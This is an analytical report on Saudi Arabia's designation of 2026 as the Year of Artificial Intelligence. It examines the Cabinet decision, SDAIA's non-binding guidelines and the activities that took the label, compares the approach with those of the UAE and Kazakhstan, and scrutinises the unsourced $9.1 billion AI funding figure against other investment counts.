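# Saudi Arabia's Year of Artificial Intelligence, 2026

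## The Cabinet decision and the institutions behind it

Saudi Arabia's Cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence on Tuesday 10 March 2026, in a video meeting led by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which leads national AI policy, then launched a logo for the year and issued guidelines on how to mark it. On the day of the decision, the state-run Saudi Press Agency also published a list of the Kingdom's AI achievements, including $9.1 billion in funding for AI companies. Much of the press coverage drew on that list, but none of its items appear in the Cabinet's own statement.

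### The meeting of 10 March 2026

AI was a small item on a wartime agenda. According to the English text of the Cabinet's statement, in Alriyadh Daily's *HRH the Crown Prince Chairs Cabinet Session*, the Crown Prince first briefed ministers on his recent phone calls with foreign leaders about the regional situation. The Cabinet then condemned Iran's attacks on Saudi Arabia, the other Gulf states and several more countries, and accused Iran of striking civilian targets, airports and oil facilities. It asserted the Kingdom's right to defend its territory and praised the air defences for shooting down missiles and drones. Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'* (2026), a short report from the same day, covers both the Year of AI and the attacks, with the Year of AI first.

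Alriyadh Daily's version of the statement ends with nine decisions, most of them memoranda of understanding with foreign governments and organisations, including ones on political consultations with Malaysia, tourism with Hungary and San Marino, and real estate with Qatar. The ninth reads, in full, "Approving the designation of 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence." A longer Arabic version in the newspaper Okaz ends with twelve, and the AI year is the eleventh. Neither version includes a budget, a target, a lead agency or an instruction to ministries for the AI year.

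The designation of 10 March, as published, named the year but, unlike some other Cabinet approvals, set no binding rules and created no legal framework. In the item directly above the AI year in Okaz's list, the Cabinet approved Gulf rules on protecting children during investigations, expressly in their mandatory form. In August 2026 it approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a UNESCO-sponsored body in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) explains that this approval gave the centre a legal and regulatory framework.

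SDAIA's president, Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi, commented on the decision the same day. In Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*, he calls it a step towards "national momentum" around innovation and asks public bodies, companies and the general public to take part, though his appeal does not bind other agencies. A fuller version of his statement in Okaz describes the year as a national event and a chance to unify the country's efforts. He also mentioned the fourth Global AI Summit, which SDAIA then planned for September.

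The logo followed on 11 March. It joins a palm tree, the national emblem, to the letters "AI", in green for the flag and blue for digital technology. A line in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the Cabinet had approved the logo as well as the name, but neither published list of decisions mentions a logo.

### Who answers to whom

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and its ministers answer to the king. The Cabinet, formally the Council of Ministers, is the main executive body and also approves laws and treaties. King Salman appointed his son prime minister in 2022 but has still chaired some sessions himself.

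Other bodies work on items before they reach the Cabinet. Okaz's text lists the Shura Council, an appointed advisory assembly that had studied some of that day's subjects, as well as the Cabinet's General Committee and its Bureau of Experts. It also lists two ministerial councils, one for political and security affairs and one for economic and development affairs, both chaired by the Crown Prince. Neither version of the statement specifies which of these bodies handled the AI year.

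Official statements about AI almost always refer to Vision 2030, the programme the government launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. The programme covers areas ranging from tourism to the civil service. AI became part of it as one of the industries that might bring in income when oil no longer does, and as a way to run public services more cheaply.

King Salman created SDAIA by royal decree on 30 August 2019 and attached it directly to the prime minister. The Crown Prince is both prime minister and chairman of SDAIA's board, so Al-Ghamdi, the agency's president, works under him in both roles. SDAIA leads the National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence, which has six pillars: ambition, competencies, policies, investment, innovation and ecosystem. Besides promoting AI, the agency enforces the data-protection law, which covers how others handle personal data,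 and runs some of the largest government data systems. These include Nafath, the login that residents use for government services, and the Tawakkalna app.

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), led by Abdullah Alswaha, has been involved in the digital economy for longer than SDAIA. As an ordinary ministry, it answers to the prime minister through the Cabinet. Its minister also chairs the board of the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecommunications operators and cloud services. MCIT does not lead the national AI strategy but, like SDAIA, it publicises the country's progress in AI. MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026) reports Alswaha's remarks on computing, investment and national talent. Later in the year, the ministry recalled the designation of 10 March when it presented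 findings from a World Bank report.

Most of the state's money for AI companies goes through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, which invests at home and abroad. PIF has a separate reporting line, to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, and the Crown Prince also chairs its board. It founds companies as well as buying shares in them. The Public Investment Fund (2025) counted 103 companies that it had established since 2017, in press material that FTI Consulting distributed for it in the United States.

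That material concerned Humain, the AI company that the Crown Prince launched under PIF in May 2025. PIF wanted it to streamline data-centre projects, buy hardware and speed up the adoption of AI in industries such as energy, health care, manufacturing and finance. Humain also develops ALLaM, a large language model built for Arabic. During 2025 it absorbed an earlier state venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, and PIF and the state-controlled oil company Aramco announced that Aramco would buy a minority stake in Humain (Wamda, 2025). That deal was still pending when the Cabinet named the year. It closed on 1 November 2026, leaving PIF with 51% of Humain and Aramco with 49% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is to contribute $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, together with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires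 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

The Crown Prince heads the Cabinet that named the year, the agency that promotes it (SDAIA) and the fund that controls the main state AI company (PIF). When SDAIA and PIF agree on a number, or MCIT repeats it, their agreement adds little evidence that the number is correct, because none of the three is independent of the others.

### Earlier named years

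Saudi Arabia has named years after themes since 2020. The Ministry of Culture began the practice, choosing one element of the national heritage at a time and building a programme of events around it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Celebrates Years of Cultural Icons*, drawing on the Saudi Press Agency, describes the purpose as preserving and promoting Saudi culture at home and abroad. The themes in the table below come from *The Saudi Cultural Years List* (2026) in Saudipedia, the official online encyclopedia.

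| Year | Theme | Who named it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, extended into 2021 | Arabic calligraphy | Ministry of Culture | Ministry of Culture |
| 2022 | Saudi coffee | Ministry of Culture, in 2021 | Ministry of Culture |
| 2023 | Arabic poetry | Cabinet, under King Salman | Literature, Publishing and Translation Commission |
| 2024 | Camels | Cabinet, under King Salman, 19 December 2023 | Ministry of Culture |
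| 2025 | Handicrafts | Cabinet, 17 September 2024 | Ministry of Culture |
| 2026 | Artificial intelligence | Cabinet, under the Crown Prince, 10 March 2026 | SDAIA |

The coffee year seems to have begun as a ministerial initiative. Ajel News' *Culture Minister announces celebration of 2022 as "the Year of Saudi Coffee* (2021) reports that the culture minister announced it himself, as part of Vision 2030's Quality of Life Program. From the poetry year onwards, the Cabinet approved the name. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia designates 2023 'Year of Arabic Poetry'* reports that the Cabinet agreed the decree at a session led by the king. The Ministry of Culture was still to supervise events with partners for the camel year, which had the added aim of developing the camel business, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia designates 2024 as Year of Camels*.

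The handicrafts year shows most clearly what a programme contains. Saudipedia's *The Year of Handicrafts 2025* (2026) describes an online platform that the ministry opened on 1 January 2025, with a guide to using the year's logo. Teams of three to five people could enter a hackathon on either sustainability and marketing or design and production. Craftspeople and social-media creators could enter a video contest by filming a craft in thirty seconds, for a first prize of 10,000 riyals (about $2,700). A fashion competition drew 235 applicants, and the winning designs went on show at the 2025 Saudi Cup, a horse race. The logo guide, the Saudi Ministry of Culture's *The Year of Handicrafts 2025* (2025), sets out how the Arabic lettering and the English name fit together, and SDAIA's guidelines for 2026 are the same kind of document.

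A named year can also come with a rule. In January 2022 the Ministry of Commerce announced that restaurants, cafes, shops and roasters would have to sell "Arabic coffee" as "Saudi coffee". Arab News' *'Arabic coffee' to be officially renamed 'Saudi coffee' to strengthen local culture* (2022) links the change to the Year of Saudi Coffee. The named year was the occasion for the rule, but the ministry made it through its own announcement. To judge whether the 2026 designation led a ministry to do something new about AI, a reader would likewise need to find the ministry's own decision, budget or regulation and consider whether it would have come anyway.

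The AI year differs in some respects from earlier years in the series. Calligraphy, coffee, poetry, camels and crafts are all things that Saudis inherited and that the state wanted them to value. AI is a technology in which the state is the largest investor, and the agency that runs the year is also responsible for the policy it celebrates. That agency has an interest in the country's AI ranking, while the Ministry of Culture had no comparable ranking to protect in the earlier years.

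The timing is also odd. The Cabinet named 2024 and 2025 before those years began, and the Ministry of Culture had three and a half months to prepare for the Year of Handicrafts in 2025. The Cabinet did not give SDAIA the AI year until almost ten weeks into 2026, during a war. Saudipedia nevertheless puts the AI year at the end of its list of cultural years, without noting the change of subject.

### The claims in the March release

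The list of achievements comes from a separate text, the March release, which appears in English in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*. The page is undated, but it refers to the Cabinet's approval "today", which places it on 10 March. *Saudi Arabia declares 2026 'Year of Artificial Intelligence', SDAIA unveils official logo* (Gad, 2026) attributes the account of AI progress to the Saudi Press Agency. The release's claims are listed below, with a note on what each one refers to.

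| Subject | Claim in the March release | Note |
|---|---|---|
| World ranking | 14th in the 2025 Global AI Index | A composite index, which weights and adds many separate indicators |
| AI models | "A leading position" in the Arab world in model development | No ranking or count attached |
| Public spending | Government spending on emerging technologies up by more than 56% in 2024 | A wider category than AI |
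| Company funding | $9.1 billion secured by AI companies | No period, source or list of companies |
| Supercomputing | Launch of Shaheen III | A research machine at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology |
| Data centre | Hexagon, 480 megawatts (MW), the world's largest government data facility | Megawatts measure the electrical power that a data centre can use |
| Government data | A National Data Lake joining more than 430 government systems | A shared store for data from public bodies |
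| Specialists | More than 11,000 trained | No definition of a specialist |
| Public training | More than one million participants reached by SAMAI | A national programme of free online AI courses |
| Diplomacy | First Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI | An intergovernmental group on AI policy |
| Ethics | Host of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics | The UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh |

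"A leading position" in model development is a weaker claim than first place, and the English release uses "first" only for membership of the Global Partnership. According to the release, SAMAI "reached" a million "participants". In Okaz's version of his statement, Al-Ghamdi credits SDAIA with training more than a million citizens within a single year. These claims differ because the people SAMAI reached were not necessarily trained, nor were they necessarily citizens.

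The $9.1 billion figure needs the most care because it is easy to credit to the Cabinet. Neither Alriyadh Daily's text of the Cabinet statement nor Okaz's longer one contains the number or any other achievement in AI. The figure comes from the news agency's release, and the press then combined the two. Arab News opened its report with the Cabinet's approval and further down gave the funding total as fact. Zawya went straight from the approval to the money, so a reader could well take the sum for the Cabinet's own finding. Zawya also attributes the funding to "companies operating in the Kingdom", where the release has only "AI companies". Zawya's phrase could include a foreign company with an office in Riyadh, and the release's phrase could also include one without an office there.

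## What the designation asked of public bodies, and what they did

The Cabinet named the year without telling ministries what to do about it. Later in March, SDAIA issued a manual in Arabic and English, *The Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026 Brand Guidelines* (2026). Nine of its 28 numbered pages introduce the year and suggest ways to take part, and the other nineteen cover the logo, colours, typeface and patterns.

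### What the guidelines contain

SDAIA describes the year as a national initiative that it proposed under its mandate "to highlight the Kingdom's efforts in artificial intelligence". The stated aim is to raise public awareness of AI and spread a culture of using data and AI. The Arabic text also includes a passage, missing from the English translation, on helping public, private and non-profit bodies develop and adopt AI tools to improve services and make the economy more competitive. Someone who reads only the English would think the year was more of a publicity campaign than SDAIA intended.

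The manual lists five goals:

- establishing the Kingdom as a leading AI nation in the eyes of the world
- speeding up the adoption of "smart technologies" across sectors
- stimulating innovation and technology start-ups
- training Saudis in data and AI
- spreading knowledge of technology and encouraging organisations to work together

None of the goals has a number or a date, so nobody could say in December whether the country had met them.

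On taking part, the key word is "encouraged". SDAIA encourages organisations to adopt initiatives that fit their existing mandates, and offers ten models:

1. Launch an AI project or service in the organisation's own field.
2. Build AI into existing plans and programmes.
3. Hold conferences and forums.
4. Run training.
5. Run competitions and hackathons.
6. Publicise success stories.
7. Produce awareness and media content.
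8. Form partnerships with universities, research centres and technology companies.
9. Use the year's logo and visual identity.
10. Run community initiatives.

Several of these require nothing new. A ministry could take part by pointing out the AI in a project it already had, writing up an old success or putting the palm-tree logo on a conference it was going to hold anyway. SDAIA also sets a general principle that activities should relate to the organisation's specialism, fit its objectives and "provide clear added value". But it does not ask anyone to submit a plan, and it does not say who would judge the added value. It expects the principle to produce "a unified and integrated national image" in the media.

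SDAIA uses firm language only in its design rules. The logo "must not be used" below 50 millimetres wide in print or 150 pixels on screen, and stretching it, rotating it or changing its colours is "strictly prohibited". Such wording is normal for a brand manual, which is what the English title calls the document, and SDAIA sets no penalty for breaking the rules. The Arabic introduction describes the manual as an advisory reference for organisations planning activities, while the English version calls it "a primary reference", which sounds weightier.

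SDAIA's press release, carried in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Issues Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026's Guidelines to Unify National Efforts* (2026), made the manual sound even weightier, describing the guidelines as "a national roadmap" within a "structured national framework that ensures alignment among entities". A roadmap would normally have milestones and someone responsible for each, but the manual has neither. At the end of the release, SDAIA "called on everyone" to use the guidelines.

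### Claims of a binding mandate

Like the Cabinet's statement, SDAIA's manual and press release set no budget, numerical target, deadline for public bodies, duty to report or penalty.

Arabic Agentic AI's *Saudi Year of AI 2026* says that the designation "creates a government-wide mandate for AI integration" and contrasts it with voluntary schemes. The page cites no decree or circular, and the guidelines contradict it because they describe a scheme that only "encourages" organisations to choose from ten models.

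AI in Arabia's *Saudi Arabia Makes It Official* (2026) is more specific. It says the year will bring quarterly bulletins on ten Vision 2030 indicators, a budget circular from SDAIA and a league table ranking government bodies by their use of AI. It also quotes SDAIA's president, Al-Ghamdi, as calling the year "a delivery plan with measurable targets for every ministry". The site gives no source for the quotation, and SDAIA's manual contains no target for any ministry. No official page supports the claim about the league table either. In April the site offered a fair test of the year, predicting that it would become "a branding exercise" if SDAIA failed to publish the table.

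Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority, which oversees online public services, publishes an annual index of public bodies' readiness to adopt emerging technologies, including AI, robotics and the Internet of Things. Zawya (2026) lists the top 20 bodies for 2026, beginning with the Ministry of Interior, the Ministry of Energy and CST. The index predates the designation, since the 2026 edition was its fourth, according to a second report on Zawya (2026). The two reports differ on the headline figure of 76.04%. In one it is the share of government entities that are ready, and in the other, more plausibly, it is the overall score of the 54 bodies that took part.

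SDAIA has its own index, which is the closest thing to a scorecard for AI in government. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Launches 'National AI Index' to Measure Saudi Govt Readiness* describes an assessment with three pillars, seven dimensions and 23 subcategories. More than 180 representatives of government bodies attended the launch of the first cycle. SDAIA presented the index as part of its regular work as the national reference for data and AI and did not mention the Year of AI.

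The closest thing to a mandate also came separately from the designation. On 29 June SDAIA published a draft policy called "AI First", meant to increase the use of AI in public bodies, and asked for comments. The headline of Akhbaar24's *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة "الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً"* refers to directing government bodies to adopt the policy, but its summary describes the policy as a draft. It was apparently still unfinished in September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia's Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026) quotes SDAIA's chief strategy officer, Abdullah Alkhodairi, as saying the country was "moving toward" an AI-first approach. If SDAIA makes the policy binding, the obligation will come from the policy itself, which SDAIA could have drafted without the designation.

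### The calendar of activities

Some of the year's AI news came too early to be an effect of the designation. Middle East AI News' *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists five big initiatives that the Kingdom announced in 2026 before the Cabinet met, including a mandatory AI curriculum for universities, a national training scheme for workers and the planned government data centre.

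The table sorts the main events after March by the guidelines' own models.

| Date in 2026 | Activity | Closest models | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 June | Global AI Show Riyadh | Conferences | A private trade fair that adopted the label |
| 30 June (announced) | MCIT and Microsoft's AI FOR EVERYONE event | Success stories | A new event about existing programmes |
| 27 July | CST's guide to AI adoption | Awareness content | A new document |
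| 31 August–3 September | LEAP technology fair | Conferences, training, partnerships | An existing fair with new training schemes |
| 14–17 September | UNESCO forum on AI ethics | Conferences | Fourth edition of an international series |
| 15–17 September | Global AI Summit | Conferences | Planned in 2025, then postponed to 2027 |
| 19 November | SDAIA's university programme | Training, conferences | New, and named after the year |

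MCIT's event with Microsoft celebrated work already done, including a programme that had trained more than 16,000 Saudi women in AI and another that had reached 1,500 lecturers outside computing (MCIT, 2026). Microsoft also had new plans to open an innovation centre in Riyadh by the end of the year and to run two hackathons with the ministry. The ministry's account does not mention the Year of AI, although the event would have fitted the guidelines.

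The largest of these events was LEAP, an annual technology fair that MCIT organises with several partners. The 2026 fair was the fifth edition, and the sixth will be held in April 2027, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026). Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* (2026) presents the fair as a display of Saudi ambitions in AI, cloud computing and data centres. Part of the programme showcased existing systems, such as the government app Tawakkalna. In MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Day Two Sessions Highlight Integrated Government Services* (2026), officials describe how the app came to offer more than 1,700 services.

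The fourth day brought new commitments, and these had numbers. MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Sees Announcement of Global Initiatives, Academies to Empower National Capabilities* (2026) lists training schemes with foreign companies:

- Google is to give a million university students access to its Gemini AI tools.
- A Microsoft academy aims to reach one million people, and three million by 2030.
- Scale AI, an American company that prepares data for AI developers, is to help train 100,000 people by 2030.
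- Artefact, a data consultancy, is opening a school that aims for more than 20,000 graduates by 2034.

Saudi public bodies are willing to publish targets for AI. MCIT set these in partnerships with companies, and several of the targets have deadlines well beyond 2026. Its announcement again does not mention the Year of AI.

The Global AI Summit should have been SDAIA's own main event of the year, but on 6 August SDAIA postponed it from 15–17 September 2026 to 7–9 September 2027. Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026) gives the official reason that the summit's international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was changing so quickly. Even a successful summit in 2026 would have been weak evidence that the designation had caused anything, since Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025)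 had given the original dates in November 2025, four months before the designation.

Riyadh did host an international AI meeting in the week when the summit had been due. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) describes the meeting, the fourth forum in a UNESCO series, with SDAIA as the local host. Akhbaar24's *40 برنامجًا أكاديميًا للذكاء الاصطناعي منذ بداية العام* reports that Al-Ghamdi announced there that more than 40 academic programmes in AI had begun since the start of the year. His count includes the ten weeks before the Cabinet's decision, and new degree programmes usually take more than six months to plan.

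The clearest product of the designation was the Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities, which SDAIA launched on 19 November. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Launches Year of Artificial Intelligence Initiative Across Universities in Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists seminars, panel discussions, training workshops, interactive booths and specialist consultations. Hassan's *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities* (2026) adds that SDAIA will run it with universities across the country. The aims include turning academic ideas into working products, which is ambitious for a programme launched six weeks before the year ended, but SDAIA may well continue it into 2027.

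The label was also applied to older work. In June Okaz presented SDAIA's cumulative training totals as "coinciding with" the Year of AI, although most of the people in them had already been counted in the March release. The same report describes a newer effort, a second phase of SAMAI with 11 ministries. Private companies used the label too. VAP Group's *From Code to Country* (2026), a press release about its own trade fair, calls the event "the definitive anchor" of the Year of AI. The organiser counted 6,723 attendees at the fair, which shared its venue with a blockchain show and a games show. Two speakers came from public bodies, but nothing in the release suggests that SDAIA gave the fair any special status.

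### One activity examined: the CST guide

The CST guide is the best case for examining what the designation changed, because it was new, it came from a public body other than SDAIA, and CST mentioned the Year of AI. CST (2026) published the *Awareness Guide for AI Adoption in Technology Companies* on 27 July for executives and product managers. It begins with a self-assessment in which a company rates its readiness in context, data, infrastructure, skills and culture. The company then uses the results to choose projects, set their size and decide which gaps to close first. The guide covers AI in a company's internal work and in the products it sells, including AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

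CST might well have published the guide in an ordinary year. The announcement connects the two only by timing, in one sentence where the guide "coincides with" the designation. The reasons CST gives for writing the guide are its role as the technology regulator and the speed at which AI is changing the market, and both would have applied without the Cabinet's decision. CST also came near the top of the Digital Government Authority's readiness index for 2026, so it hardly needed prompting to take an interest in new technology.

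The designation may have led CST to prioritize the guide or influenced its title. The guide came four and a half months after the designation, which is long enough to write one from scratch, and an "awareness guide" is very close to the awareness content in SDAIA's list of models. An internal work plan from before March would show whether CST had already planned the guide, but CST has not published one. On the available evidence, CST would most likely have issued much the same guide without the designation, though perhaps later and with one sentence missing from the announcement. Technology companies are not required to follow the guide.

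By contrast, SDAIA's university programme would probably not have existed in that form without the designation, because the agency runs the year, created the programme and named it after the year. The programme owes more to the designation than any other activity in the table, but it is also one of the least ambitious. Universities and SDAIA could have arranged its seminars and workshops at any time.

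### How the Emirates and Kazakhstan did it

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates changed how its government was organized rather than naming a year of AI. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that the prime minister turned an existing council into the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister. The council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies before they go to the Cabinet and supervises plans to expand AI across federal operations. The government also set a goal of moving 50% of its "sectors, services and operations" to agentic AI within two years.

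Ministers in Abu Dhabi therefore answer to a committee and have a deadline, while the designation gives Saudi ministers neither. However, the Emirati announcement does not separate the council's new powers from those it held under its old name. It also does not explain how to count half of a government's operations, or how much of a service an AI agent must handle before the service qualifies. Ministries could therefore reach 50% largely by relabelling existing operations. Because the target is public, critics can still ask in 2028 whether it was met.

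Kazakhstan is the closer comparison because it named 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced it in his New Year's address and then signed a decree. According to Kupbayeva's *Widespread AI adoption*, the decree has three provisions: it names the year, instructs the government to take the measures needed to carry it out, and makes the Presidential Administration responsible for oversight. As reported, the decree is almost as short as the Saudi decision and also has no budget or targets, but it assigns responsibility for implementation and oversight, whereas the Saudi decision only names the year.

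The instruction led to a plan. By late February, while Saudi Arabia had yet to name its year, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov had approved one with eight blocks of work. The Astana Times' *From Smart Cities to AI Education* (2026) gives its targets, which include:

- digital workstations for at least 80% of civil servants
- at least 50 government services that use AI
- at least 30% of government information systems moved to a shared platform
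- AI and digital training for at least 450,000 students and teachers

El.kz's *Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts about a hundred key events in the plan. Some of the targets are poorly defined. One is to improve the quality of digital public services by at least 75%, but neither El.kz nor The Astana Times explains what that would mean. The two also disagree on the target for adopting key digital laws. The Astana Times gives it as "no more than 90%" and El.kz as "at least 90%", and only the second makes sense as a goal.

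Kazakhstan has also reported some of its progress. Government of Kazakhstan's *Внедрение новых цифровых государственных услуг* (2026) lists 16 events in the first quarter, more than 60,000 civil servants who have completed an AI course, and over 50 AI agents on the national platform. The count of agents is a different measure from the target of 50 services, and the report gives no figure for the 80% or 30% targets. The national digital strategy behind the year has separate deadlines. A plan from Government of Kazakhstan (2025) required a draft by March 2026 and reports to the Presidential Administration in July and December. According to Government of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*, the strategy now has an action plan, which includes a goal of halving delivery times for public services by 2029.

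An outsider could check at the end of December which items on Kazakhstan's list were completed, whereas the Saudi year has no official list. This doesn't prove that Kazakhstan will get more out of its year than Saudi Arabia. The Kazakh government is assessing its own work, and a plan with a hundred items can produce many events and little change.

### The case for a symbolic year

A government can have good reasons to name a year without attaching requirements to it. SDAIA's release cites coordination: hundreds of organisations are doing something with AI, and a shared name, logo and set of messages lets the public see them as parts of one effort. Al-Ghamdi also presents the year as a signal to other countries. Gad reports that, in a statement of 10 March, he said it strengthens the Kingdom's position as a technology hub and its influence over global decisions on AI. Raising awareness is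 also a reasonable aim, and it does not need a regulation.

Saudi agencies may also feel more pressure to take part than the word "encouraged" suggests. The manual opens with the Cabinet's approval and a quotation from the Crown Prince, so an official who reads it knows that he backs the initiative. An invitation could therefore move a Saudi agency as effectively as an order would elsewhere, while leaving it free to choose something useful. Binding targets also have drawbacks, especially if agencies rush to buy AI systems to reach a required percentage.

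These points justify having a symbolic year, but they describe this one less well. Coordination needs information, and SDAIA never asks organisations for their plans in its manual. The manual coordinates only appearance, and even there the results were patchy. MCIT, a ministry with a large part in the country's AI work, did not mention the year in its announcements about the Microsoft event and the LEAP academies. The year clearly signalled that AI was a priority, but the state had already shown this by founding Humain and planning the data centres.

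Arabic Agentic AI also argues that a public declaration "creates accountability" because it commits the government to measurable progress. That could be true if the declaration included a measure of progress, but this one did not. SDAIA could still supply one by publishing a list of what public bodies did under the label, what each activity cost and which activities were new. Until it does, the case for real progress rests on the figures for money, training and computing power that officials present alongside the designation, and those have to be judged on their own records.

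## Funding records and the $9.1 billion figure

The March release is the earliest known official source for the $9.1 billion figure in English or Arabic, and it gives no breakdown. Other records of investment in Saudi AI companies in 2025 are far lower, ranging from $235 million to $2.03 billion. The official figure almost certainly includes more than investors' purchases of shares in private AI companies. The most likely additions are state funding and planned spending on data centres.

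### The search for a source

The sites that rewrote the release left the year of the $9.1 billion unclear. CXO Insight ME dates the rise in government technology spending to 2024 but gives no year for the company funding. Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Arabia declares 2026 Year of Artificial Intelligence* mentions both in a sentence that begins "In 2024", which implies that both date from that year. In *Year of the Machine*, an essay on an unofficial website about Vision 2030, Vanderbilt dates the funding to 2025 and says it came through 70 deals, but cites no document for either detail. The essay's summary also calls the $9.1 billion an "investment pipeline", which normally means deals that have not yet closed.

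If there were 70 deals, they averaged $130 million each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses investment data from the firm Quid, puts the average private AI investment worldwide at $66.5 million in 2025, when OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round. Saudi start-ups raised much less. In July 2025 the Saudi company Lucidya raised $30 million in a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round. Bloomberg's *Aramco's VC Arm Backs Record AI Funding Round for Saudi Startup* (2025) calls it the largest such raise by an AI company in the Kingdom. A few very large deals would therefore have to account for most of the $9.1 billion.

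MEED's *Saudi companies attract $1.7bn in AI funding* (2024) reports a smaller figure of the same kind, from a study that SDAIA released in September 2024, just before that year's Global AI Summit. If the March figure of $9.1 billion is an update of SDAIA's, Saudi AI companies raised another $7.4 billion in eighteen months. That is possible, but nothing in the March release connects the two figures.

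MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (August 2026) mentions the designation and gives more than a dozen statistics on the Kingdom's technology sector, but not the $9.1 billion funding total.

### What a funding total can include

"Funding" can describe several kinds of money, and some of it may never arrive:

- Venture rounds, in which investors buy new shares in a young private company. Lucidya's $30 million is an example.
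- Private equity, in which investors buy larger stakes in more established private companies.
- Debt, which the company has to repay.
- State capital, which can take the form of shares or loans. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund signed two agreements to finance Humain's AI infrastructure, worth up to $667 million according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
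- Announced spending, in which a company says what it plans to build. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 includes a $5 billion infrastructure deal between Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Humain, announced in May.
- Memoranda of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and do not bind either side to spend anything. Sharikat Mubasher's *SDAIA pacts with US tech giants to reshape AI future in Kingdom* describes one between SDAIA and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks.

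Careful estimates of global AI investment in 2025 can also differ by more than a factor of two, because they count different things. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts venture investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion. Stanford HAI's figure is $344.7 billion, which includes private equity, and it rises to $581.7 billion with acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

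Stanford HAI's figures would leave out most of the money that goes into building data centres. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which uses the same Quid records, notes that these records exclude publicly traded companies and companies' own spending on research or infrastructure. If Amazon spends its own money on a data centre in Saudi Arabia, the Stanford figures do not include it, though a Saudi official adding up "AI investment" might well do so.

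### Counts of Saudi investment

MAGNiTT, a data firm that tracks start-up deals in emerging markets, has the narrowest count. It recorded $235 million in AI venture funding for Saudi Arabia in 2025, from 68 deals, according to EnterpriseAM's *MENA AI funding hits USD 858 mn in 2025*. The total includes both "AI-native" companies, which build their core operations on AI and raised $170 million, and "AI-enabled" ones, which use AI as a tool.

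Arab News' *Saudi Arabia tops Middle East venture capital market with $1.7bn haul* (2026) gives MAGNiTT's total for venture capital in all sectors as $1.72 billion from 257 deals. Saudi Venture Capital Company's *Venture capital records two historic milestones* (2026), a press release from a state-owned investor, gives $1.66 billion from 254 deals. These figures are close enough to leave little doubt about the size of the Saudi venture market.

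Saudi Venture Capital also published a broader investment figure in July 2026. Arab News' *International investors deploy $5.3bn into Saudi Arabia's private markets in 2025* (2026) reports that foreign investors put $5.3 billion of private capital into the Kingdom in 2025, about 60% of the total, which implies roughly $8.8 billion from all investors across all sectors. "Private capital" usually covers private equity and private lending as well as venture capital.

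| Source | What it covers in 2025 | Amount | $9.1 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGNiTT | Venture capital for Saudi AI companies | $235 million | 39 |
| MAGNiTT | Venture capital, all sectors | $1.72 billion | 5.3 |
| Stanford HAI | Private investment in Saudi AI companies | $2.03 billion | 4.5 |
| Saudi Venture Capital | Private capital, all sectors (implied) | about $8.8 billion | 1.03 |

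Stanford HAI's $2.03 billion figure for AI is larger than MAGNiTT's figure for all sectors combined, so it cannot consist only of venture capital as MAGNiTT counts it. Quid includes private equity, which could explain the difference. Quid and MAGNiTT may also differ on which companies they count as Saudi or as AI.

The two sources also rank the Gulf states differently. MAGNiTT puts the United Arab Emirates well ahead of Saudi Arabia in AI venture funding for 2025, with $519 million, although one $250 million round made up nearly half of that. In Stanford HAI's list of the fifteen largest recipients for the year, Saudi Arabia is tenth and the Emirates do not appear, which puts them below $970 million. One or two large Saudi deals outside the venture market would explain the difference, but Stanford HAI's chapter does not list the deals behind each country's total.

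### Which definitions could produce $9.1 billion

A broader definition of AI would not explain the $9.1 billion figure, because venture funding for all Saudi start-ups in 2025 came to less than a fifth of that amount.

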